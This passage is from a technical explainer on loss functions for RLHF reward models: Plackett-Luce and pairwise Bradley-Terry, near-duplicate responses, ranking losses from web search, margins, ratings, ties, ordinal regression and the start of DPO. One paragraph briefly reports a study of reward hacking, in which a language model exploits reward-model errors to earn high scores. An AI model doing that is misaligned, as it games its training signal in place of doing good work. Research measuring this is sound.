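D is then the only response left, so its position adds no loss. The total loss is 1.82, which corresponds to a 16% probability for this ranking. The second choice contributes most of the loss because the model scores B above C.

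With two responses, there is only one choice, and its probability is the Bradley-Terry formula. The two models also agree about any pair within a longer list. Take responses i and j. As long as both are available, the odds of picking i rather than j are e^(rᵢ) to e^(rⱼ), whatever else is on the list. The judge must eventually pick one of them first, so

P(i ranks above j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

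In the example, the model therefore gives C a 38% chance of ranking above B, whatever the scores of A and D.

### Choosing only the best response

The first step of the Plackett-Luce model can be used as a loss by itself. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers four responses and asked only for the best one. They trained the reward model on the negative logarithm of that response's softmax probability, although the formula in the paper lacks the minus sign. In the running example, the loss for choosing A is 0.515.

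The researchers asked labelers to choose among four responses, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more responses. With 5,000 such choices, they trained a version of GPT-2 to continue text in a given style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. The choices were noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on one of these tasks and 46% on the other.

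The slopes of the losses show how each loss changes the scores of the responses in the example. In this table, a positive number means that the loss raises the response's score.

| | All pairs (sum) | Plackett-Luce | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.53 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| C | +0.71 | +0.54 | −0.13 |
| B | −0.71 | −0.58 | −0.22 |
| D | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Loss | 2.08 | 1.82 | 0.515 |

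The two losses that use the whole ranking push C up and B down, which corrects the mistake. The best-of-four loss pushes down every response except A. If each score could move freely, B would fall towards C but never below it, because the judge's choice contains no information about the order of B and C.

### Why the pairs are not independent

The two models agree on every pair, but the six pairwise losses add up to 2.08, while the Plackett-Luce loss is 1.82. Adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the pairs' probabilities, which is correct only if the judge decides each pair independently. The pairs in a ranking aren't independent, because a judge who ranks A above C and C above B must also rank A above B.

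The sum of the pairwise losses over all pairs is not the negative log-likelihood of the ranking, because it treats the pairs as independent. If four responses have the same score, for example, the Plackett-Luce model gives each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 1/24. Six independent comparisons have 64 equally likely outcomes, so each ranking has a probability of 1/64, and the 24 rankings together have a probability of only 37.5%. The other 62.5% goes to outcomes that contain a cycle, such as A over C, C over B and B over A, which no ranking can produce.

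Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the InstructGPT method is sound under two assumptions, even though it treats dependent pairs as independent. The assumptions are that judges follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Both losses then recover the true weights as the number of rankings n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

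They also proved that the Plackett-Luce loss is more efficient with large samples, meaning that its estimates vary less from one dataset to another. This follows because maximum likelihood makes the best use of large samples when the model is correct. In simulations with up to 500 rankings and three features, the Plackett-Luce estimates had smaller errors, and the advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. Their error bound for smaller samples is worse for Plackett-Luce because it grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

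The advantage is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. Choosing the best of two responses is one comparison, choosing the best of three gives as much information about the scores as 1.33 independent comparisons, and choosing the best of four gives as much as 1.5. A full ranking of four combines these three choices, so it is equivalent to 3.8 comparisons. A ranking of nine is equivalent to 12.3. The all-pairs loss extracts 3.6 and 10.8, so splitting the ranking into pairs loses only about 6% of the information with four responses and 12% with nine. Most of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine are still redundant, which fits the correlation that Ouyang and colleagues observed.

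Accurate score estimates can still lead to poor choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 points on average, however much data there is. This happens when the data rarely include some of the responses, so their scores remain uncertain and one may look best by chance. They propose lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. In their view, the penalty in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning for drifting from the starting model serves a similar purpose.

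Both methods remain in use. Lambert reports that the developers of Starling, an early family of open models trained with RLHF, used the Plackett-Luce loss. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses the same loss to fit a linear model to rankings, with each response's results on a written rubric as inputs. For responses from two of three language model families, the linear model agreed with existing reward models about as well as they agreed with one another. This is weak evidence of quality because the existing models may share errors, and the paper cautions that closer agreement is not necessarily desirable. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies Plackett-Luce to ranked segments of behaviour in a simulated environment, and argues that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards its joint structure.

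### Near-duplicate responses

The Plackett-Luce model assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what other options are available. The assumption follows from the softmax, in which the ratio is always e^(rᵢ) / e^(rⱼ).

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show how independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails for text. Suppose a language model guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the possible answers are "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers should all still choose "dog", while the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. But a softmax with equal scores, which fit the two-answer case, gives each of the three answers a third.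 If a developer instead fits the scores to the three-answer shares, "dog" scores 0.69 higher than "cat", and the model wrongly predicts that 67% of people would choose "dog" over "cat".

The failure comes from assuming, as the Bradley-Terry model does, that a judge's perception of each response's quality is off by an independent Gumbel error. A judge who especially likes one wording of an answer will probably also like a close paraphrase, so the errors are not independent.

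Adding more answers from the preferred model can reverse the preference that a reward model learns. Xu and colleagues compared short GPT-3.5 answers with more informative GPT-4 answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. A large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers. When each query had one answer from each model, the reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, and annotators with the same preference chose the best one, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher.

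If 70% of judges prefer the longer kind of answer and choose at random among three near-copies of it, each copy wins about 23% of the time and the short answer wins 30%. The short answer therefore gets the highest score. With three copies, this happens whenever fewer than 75% of judges prefer the longer kind.

The two losses give different results on full rankings of the same four answers. Suppose 70% of judges rank all three copies of the long answer above the short one, the other 30% rank the short one first, and everyone orders the copies at random.

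| Loss | Score gap, long minus short | Predicted preference for long |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.85 | 70% |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.37 | 80% |
| Best of four | −0.25 | 44% |

The all-pairs loss recovers the correct figure, because 70% of judges prefer each long answer to the short one. The Plackett-Luce loss exaggerates the preference because it treats each ranking that puts the long answers on top as three successive choices against the short answer, although the judge expressed one preference three times. The efficiency result of Zhu and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it holds only when judges follow the Plackett-Luce model. The all-pairs loss uses the data slightly less efficiently when that model is right but can be more accurate when it is wrong.

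Splitting rankings into pairs only partly solves the problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that adding near-duplicate responses can substantially change the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on squared scores. This happens because of the fit's link to Borda count, which ranks responses by average win rate. In the earlier example, 60% of judges rank three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. B comes first with an average win rate of 70%, against 60% for A. If three near-copies of B were added, each would split its comparisons with B evenly, lowering B's average to 58%. A would stay at 60% and move to the top, although no judge's opinion had changed.

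They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the dataset and more weight to unusual ones, for example by measuring distances between numerical representations of the texts. They prove that this makes the scores robust to near-duplicates. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as judges, adding copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

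### Ranking losses from web search

Researchers in web search faced the same choice between pairs and whole lists, and several of their losses now appear in work on language models. ListMLE, from 2008, is the Plackett-Luce loss under another name. ListNet and LambdaRank also use graded labels, which can show how good each response is as well as where it ranks.

ListNet turns the labels into a target probability for each response and compares it with the softmax of the scores. If ψₖ is the label of response k, the loss is

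−Σₖ (ψₖ / Σⱼ ψⱼ) ln (e^(rₖ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ))

When only one response has a non-zero label, ListNet is the same as the best-of-four loss. With graded labels, it stops widening the gaps between scores once the softmax matches the targets. One way to get labels from a ranking is to use each response's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. In the running example, this gives A, C, B and D labels of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, and A's target probability is 44%. The model already gives A 60%, so ListNet lowers the best response's probability.

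LambdaRank keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair but multiplies it by a weight that depends on the responses' positions in the model's current ranking:

|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

Here G = 2^ψ − 1 is the value of a response with label ψ, and τ is its position when the responses are sorted by model score from highest to lowest. The weight is the change in discounted cumulative gain (DCG) from swapping the two responses. DCG measures search quality by adding up the values of the items in a list, counting those near the top more heavily.

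With the labels above, LambdaRank's weights reduce the misranked pair (C, B)'s share of the total push in the running example from 39% under the unweighted Bradley-Terry loss to 14%. C and B occupy the middle positions, so swapping them would change the DCG very little. The combined share of the three pairs that include A rises from 33% to 76%. This emphasis on the top of the list suits best-of-n selection.

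On a single pair where 70% of judges prefer one response, LambdaRank's position weight is the same whichever response a judge prefers, so it learns the same score gap as the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce losses, 0.85. ListNet with average win rates learns a gap of 0.41, because counting half a win for each response against itself changes the targets from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%.

### The LiPO comparison

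Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, compared seven losses on the same ranked lists. They trained language models directly, using scores computed from the models' own probabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference models with a scoring head.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses from a fine-tuned language model with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model compared every pair, and each response's average predicted win rate became its label. The researchers then trained copies of the smaller model with each loss on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in dialogue. The pairwise losses used every pair among the eight responses. PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged how often the trained models' responses beat the reference texts in the datasets.

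| Loss | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| ListNet softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise Bradley-Terry | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE (Plackett-Luce) | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LambdaRank weights | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way, so the advantage of LambdaRank weights over the plain Bradley-Terry loss is clear in dialogue but not in summaries. ListMLE did no better than splitting the lists into pairs, despite the theoretical advantage of its Plackett-Luce loss. One possible reason is that the labels came from a model's pairwise judgments rather than from judges who choose as Plackett-Luce assumes.

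Liu and colleagues attribute ListNet's weak results to the labels. The softmax loss works best when only a few items in a list are relevant, as with clicks on search results, but all eight sampled responses are plausible. ListNet's targets are also rather flat, since the best of eight responses would have a target probability of only 23% even if the preference model were certain of every comparison.

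Human raters favoured LambdaRank weights more strongly. They chose the LambdaRank summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for the Bradley-Terry loss and 16% for ListMLE. In dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%, with ties making up the rest. The average quality ratings were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5 for summaries.

LambdaRank's weighting was also the only method that improved steadily as the lists grew longer. Each weight combines a difference in value with a difference in position, and holding either one constant gave worse results, so the gain came from using both. The gain shrank to between one and two percentage points when the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter language model.

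These experiments give LambdaRank an advantage, because its weights use the graded labels while the Bradley-Terry and ListMLE losses use only the order. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the losses on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt without grading them. LambdaRank weights again had the highest win rate, at 27.1%, against 25.5% for the Bradley-Terry loss and 23.5% for ListMLE. But the validation set had only 155 prompts, so the lead over Bradley-Terry is only two or three prompts.

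## Margins and ratings: using how much better a response is

Labelers often mark how much better the chosen response is, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use that grade. Developers usually add the grade to the loss as a target margin inside the logistic function, a weight outside it, or a rating that the model learns to predict.

### The three formulas

Meta used a target margin for the reward models behind its Llama 2 chatbot, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. The loss subtracts the target margin m from the score gap Δ:

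−ln σ(Δ − m)

The stronger the labeler's preference, the larger m is.

At Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved m outside the logarithm:

−m ln σ(Δ)

Scaled Bradley-Terry multiplies each pair's loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset one, two or three times.

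Regression needs no pairs. Judges rate each response separately, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the model learns to predict the rating g with a squared-error loss:

(r(x, y) − g)²

The push that widens the score gap Δ is σ(m − Δ) when m is a target margin and m × σ(−Δ) when m is a weight. Regression pushes each score r toward its rating g separately, with a strength of 2(g − r). Half the difference between the pushes on the two responses is comparable to the push in the other losses, and it equals the difference between the two ratings minus Δ.

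The table shows the push for the gaps of 2.5 and −0.5 from the four-response example. "Slightly better" means that m or the rating difference is 1, and "much better" means that it is 3.

| Loss | Gap 2.5, slightly better | Gap 2.5, much better | Gap −0.5, slightly better | Gap −0.5, much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Target margin | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
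| Weight | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 1.87 |
| Squared error | −1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

A target margin mostly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With m = 3, a gap of 2.5 receives the same push that the Bradley-Terry loss gives to the misranked pair. A weight of 3 triples every push, so the misranked pair still receives about eight times as much as the correctly ranked one. Of these losses, only regression can narrow a gap. If the ratings differ by one point, a gap of 2.5 is too large, and training reduces it.

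A logistic loss keeps widening the gap between a pair's scores even after it reaches the target margin m. When the gap equals m, the gradient with respect to the gap still has magnitude 0.5, whereas a hinge loss's gradient is zero from that point on.

### The effect on calibration

A target margin makes the score gap larger than the judges' level of agreement justifies. If a share p of judges prefer the first response, training comes to rest where the pushes from the two groups balance:

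p × σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) × σ(m + Δ)

The right side has a plus sign because the gap is −Δ for judges who choose the second response. Writing u for e^Δ and multiplying out gives

(1 − p)u² − (2p − 1)e^m u − p = 0

For p = 0.7 and m = 1, the positive solution is u = 4.18, so the gap is ln 4.18, or 1.43. The logistic function converts this to a preference probability of 81%. A target margin of 2 raises the gap to 2.31 (91%), and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.29 (96%).

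The distortion is uneven. With m = 1, an evenly split pair keeps a gap of zero, while a 90% preference settles at 3.10 instead of the calibrated 2.20. Dividing all the scores by one number therefore can't restore calibration. A developer who used the same target margin for every pair can still recover the right probability by rearranging the balance condition:

p = σ(m + Δ) / (σ(m + Δ) + σ(m − Δ))

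This would work for a constant margin such as the one in SimPO, a method that trains language models directly on preferences. It doesn't work when m depends on the labeler's grade, because a new pair has no grade yet.

Scaled Bradley-Terry stays calibrated on the 70% pair if all judges give the same grade, because every judgment then has the same weight, which cancels out. Soft labels distort the probability in the other direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which replaces the judge's choice with a probability, for example 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for the strongest grade. If all judges on the 70% pair say "slightly better", the average target is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%, or 60% instead of 70%.

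The losses differ more when the minority feels more strongly. Suppose the 70% call their choice slightly better, while the 30% call theirs much better. The table shows the gap in favour of the majority's choice.

| Loss | Both groups say "slightly better" | Minority says "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Target margin | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Soft labels | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Weight | 0.85 | −0.25 |
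| Squared error on ratings | 0.40 | −0.20 |

With a weight or with regression, the minority's choice now scores higher, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. With a target margin, the change has little effect, because the push from a single judgment can never exceed 1 and each minority judgment was already at 0.92. Counting strength of feeling makes sense only if "much better" means about the same to different labelers.

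### Llama 2

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the chatbot and had to choose one. They then rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Over 14 weekly batches, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict.

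Meta tested the target margin on the helpfulness model, with one set of small values and one set of large values. The table lists each set in order from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", followed by the accuracy on held-out pairs of each grade.

| Target margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
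| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was at most 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs, and half a point on average. The large margins raised accuracy on clear pairs slightly more than the small margins did, but lowered it on nearly equal pairs from 55.0% to 54.3%. Nearly equal pairs have a target margin of zero in both versions, so their own loss function was the same. Unless the drop is chance, it came from the other pairs, whose larger margins caused larger updates to the parameters that all pairs share.

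*Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. But the share of nearly equal pairs rose sharply during the project, because better chatbots produced responses that were harder to tell apart.

The target margin also pushed the scores towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, and this effect was stronger with the large margins. The paper warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and recommends further work on calibration. Separately, the average score rose with human ratings of quality on a seven-point scale. This is a looser test than checking the calibration of preference probabilities, because any increasing relationship would pass it.

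### HelpSteer2-Preference

Comparisons between Bradley-Terry models and regression models had usually been unfair because the two needed different data. Wang and colleagues collected both preferences and ratings for the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators labeled most pairs. They first rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, then graded their preference on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie option.

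The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.49 for the raw grades to 0.88 for the remaining data. The cleaned dataset contains few pairs like the 70% example, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the losses handle disagreement.

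All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One group trained directly on the preferences, and another trained first by regression on the helpfulness ratings and then on the preferences. The table shows their RewardBench scores.

| Loss on preferences | Preferences only | Regression first |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Target margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight (scaled Bradley-Terry) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

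Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, slightly above the best model trained only on preferences. Predicting all five qualities lowered the score to 92.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of a preference. Several of these differences are smaller than one point, which is roughly 30 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs.

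Only training with the scaled loss improved the initial regression model. The score stayed at 93.0 with the target margin loss and fell with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Ratings and preference labels contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference between them 45.5% of the time.

The researchers then applied extrapolation to the best model. They multiplied the change in its parameters since the regression stage by 1.52, a factor they chose by search. This raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

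The advantage of the scaled loss almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the three preference losses to train language models directly. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the model trained with the plain loss scored 52.8, the one with a target margin scored 52.6, and the one with the scaled (weighted) loss scored 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about three points.

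Regression has the practical advantage of easily interpreted scores. They usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed threshold. The best combined model's scores had no fixed range and ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench.

### Training both losses at once

The two losses can also train one network at the same time. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two heads on the same hidden state. One is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other on ratings of several qualities with squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two, and the pairs and ratings can come from different responses.

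Their main concern was reward hacking, where a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters and used them for best-of-n selection on prompts from a different dataset, with n as high as 405. A larger reward model then judged the true quality of the selected responses. As n grew, quality kept rising with the joint model but fell with GRM, an earlier method that adds a text-generation loss to the reward model.

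Averaging a separate regression model with a Bradley-Terry model gave worse best-of-n results than the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the regression model had too little data to be reliable. Joint training avoided this problem. The Bradley-Terry head did about as well alone as an average of both heads, which suggests that the ratings helped by improving the shared hidden state. The larger reward model used as the judge was also trained on preferences, so the test doesn't rule out errors that the judge and the tested model share.

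### Ties

Most of these projects avoided ties. Meta and Nvidia forced labelers to choose, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs from InstructGPT's training data. Statisticians had extended the Bradley-Terry model to handle ties decades earlier.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold η:

P(first wins) = σ(Δ − η)

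P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − η)

The remaining probability is that of a tie. The loss for a win is −ln σ(Δ − η), the same as the loss with a constant target margin. This explains how such a margin affects calibration. At a gap of zero with η = 1, each response wins 27% of the time, and the other 46% are ties. Forced choices contain no ties, so fitting this formula to them moves the gap away from zero, where the formula makes ties most likely.

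Roger Davidson proposed another model in 1970:

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

A larger ν makes ties more common. Among comparisons that aren't ties, the first response wins with probability σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

These choices lead to different scores. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the first response, 20% prefer the second and 20% call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives the first response 70% of the wins and a score gap of 0.85. The Rao-Kupper model gives a gap of 0.90, with η = 0.49. Davidson's model gives 1.10, and so does dropping the ties, because both use only the three-to-one ratio among judges who chose a winner. With many pairs, Davidson's model still has an advantage over dropping ties because it treats a tie as evidence that two responses are close in quality.

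### Learning the thresholds from graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues criticize target margins, weights and soft labels for lacking a model of how people assign grades. Developers have to choose values by intuition, such as a margin of 3 or a weight of 2 for "much better", and choose again if the labeling scale changes. Afsharrad and colleagues instead propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

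Their model divides the range of score gaps into intervals, one for each grade. With three grades in each direction and a tie, there are six thresholds. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for the second response mirror those for the first, ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃. The probability that a judge gives the first response grade k or a stronger one is

P(grade k or stronger) = σ(Δ − ζₖ)

The probability of exactly grade k is the difference between two such values, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With only one grade in each direction, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

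Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 2.5, the model predicts "much better" with probability 38%, "better" with 35%, "slightly better" with 15% and a tie with 7%. The remaining 5% is the probability that a judge prefers the second response.

For the strongest grade, the loss is −ln σ(Δ − ζ₃), the Llama 2 formula with a learned target margin. For weaker grades, the loss penalizes gaps that are too large as well as those that are too small. With the thresholds above and the label "slightly better", training widens a gap of −0.5 and narrows a gap of 2.5, with a gradient of magnitude 0.61 in both cases. Like regression, the method can therefore correct an exaggerated preference, but it doesn't assume that the steps between grades are equal.

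As with the Bradley-Terry loss on separable data, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalize the squared thresholds.

They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and a successor dataset, HelpSteer3, and compared the losses on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and dataset, calculated from their results.

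| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The symmetric ordinal loss scored best in seven of the twelve comparisons. It beat the best alternative by less than two points on each benchmark, while results for the same loss varied by several points between base models. The scaled loss beat the target margin in five of six cases on RewardBench but had a lower average on RM-Bench, so it is still unclear, even with Nvidia's result, which of the two is better.

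The ordinal loss was compared with a plain Bradley-Terry loss on only one base model, trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the model made 282 errors with the ordinal loss and 433 with the plain one. When it preferred the wrong response, the average gap between the two scores was 0.50 with the ordinal loss and 3.83 with the plain one. Smaller gaps on these errors should do less damage in reinforcement learning, but they may partly reflect a smaller scale of scores, since dividing all of a model's scores by seven would also shrink the gaps without correcting any errors.

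The ordinal model also predicted the strength of preferences better. On 448 test pairs with seven possible grades, it chose the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Three models trained with the other losses had thresholds fitted after training, and the best of them reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Two of the three chose the exact grade less often than the 14% expected from random guessing, so the threshold fitting may have failed for reasons unrelated to the losses.

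Shifting every training label by one grade hardly changed the RewardBench score, because the thresholds could move to compensate. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm.

### Grading each response

The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is also ordinal, but its ordered categories describe the quality of a single response instead of the difference between two. Its loss counts a tie between two ratings as a failure. If every rating on a five-point scale is equally likely for both responses, they tie 20% of the time, so the chosen response is rated strictly higher only 40% of the time.

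Preference pairs alone don't determine where on the scale a good response belongs. The paper adds labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, and training moves their probability into the matching part of the scale. A hard boundary would stop training from separating the two responses once both were in the right region, so the method also pushes their ratings towards opposite ends. The labels raised average accuracy on three newer benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points for models of four sizes, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench for all four. The main benefit is a score that a developer can compare with a fixed threshold.

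### Setting a target margin for each pair

Grades put every pair into one of a few categories. Several papers instead estimate a separate target margin for each pair using additional comparisons or the model itself.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a judge to compare two preferences and say which is stronger. The score gap of the weaker preference then becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

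−ln σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

Training treats Δ_weak as a fixed number because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. In the four-response example, suppose a judge prefers A over D more strongly than A over C. The gap is 2.5 for (A, D) and 1.5 for (A, C), so (A, D) receives a push of σ(1.5 − 2.5), or 0.27, compared with 0.08 under the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers keep the target margin between zero and a fixed maximum because training was unstable without a limit.

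They tested the method by training language models directly through their implied scores. The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models. They used these ratings to work out which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the ratings. The table compares the results. A larger reward model judged wins against the version without a margin.

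| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |

Both versions in the last two rows use about twice as many comparisons as there are preferences. In the random version, strong preferences appear more often in the loss because they are more often the stronger of the two being compared. In the balanced version, every preference appears equally often. The balanced version was more accurate on test pairs because it ranked many more weak preferences correctly, although it did worse on strong ones. Its language model still wrote less successful answers.

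In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. The random version won 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the version that used the rating difference as the margin. All methods scored between 73.1% and 73.8% on RewardBench. Because GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons, the experiment doesn't show how reliably people could make them. Each comparison requires a judge to keep four responses in mind, often to two different prompts.

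Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, reverse the logic of Llama 2. They give larger target margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart, so that training concentrates on them. For each chosen response i and rejected response j in a training batch, they compute a cost:

C = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The similarity comes from the model's hidden states, and γ = 0.5 worked best. The cost is 0.70 for a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores, and 0.19 for a pair with a similarity of 0.3 and a score gap of 2.5. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of items at the lowest total cost, then matches chosen responses with rejected ones across the batch. A chosen response's target margin is the sum of its costs, weighted by how strongly it is matched with each rejected response. Because the matching minimizes cost, it tends to favour rejected responses that are easy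 to distinguish from the chosen one, including answers to other prompts.

With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, the method scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the Bradley-Terry loss and 66.1% for a constant target margin of 1. The figures for the other losses came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. In the researchers' own test with 20% of labels wrong, average accuracy on three test sets was 76.2%, compared with 72.4% for the Bradley-Terry loss and 74.0% for the constant margin. The advantage was much smaller at a larger scale, where an 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% on RewardBench and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 91.8%.

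Giving hard pairs larger margins is risky when judges disagree. Two responses of nearly equal quality are often similar, so they may be treated as a hard pair. A 51% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.04, but a target margin of 0.7 raises that gap by half, to 0.06, even though judges are almost evenly split.

The reward model's own confidence can also set the margin. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposed this as a cheaper alternative to human grades. According to Chittepu and colleagues, its margin is the average score gap in each training batch. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, calculate a separate value for each pair in a reward model for role-playing chatbots. Their Act-Adaptive Margin is

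m = ln π(chosen) − ln π(rejected)

where π is the probability that the reward model's own text-generation head gives to a response. The head continues to train on text so that these probabilities remain useful.

The target margin is large when the model gives a higher probability to the chosen response, and negative when it gives a higher probability to the rejected one. At a score gap of −0.5, a target margin of −1 reduces the push from 0.62 to 0.38. This limits the damage when the label is wrong, but slows the correction when the label is right and the model is wrong. The formula sums log-probabilities over all tokens in a response, so a long rejected response tends to increase the margin and a long chosen response tends to reduce it, regardless of quality.

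Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over a Bradley-Terry model in ranking role-play responses. Their full method also uses the reward model to select and rewrite additional training examples, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the margin alone.

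## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the Bradley-Terry loss to an implied score, which they compute from the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

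Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y given prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β is a positive constant. A response's score is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely.

### Derivation

The starting point is the usual objective of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For each prompt, the best policy maximizes the average of

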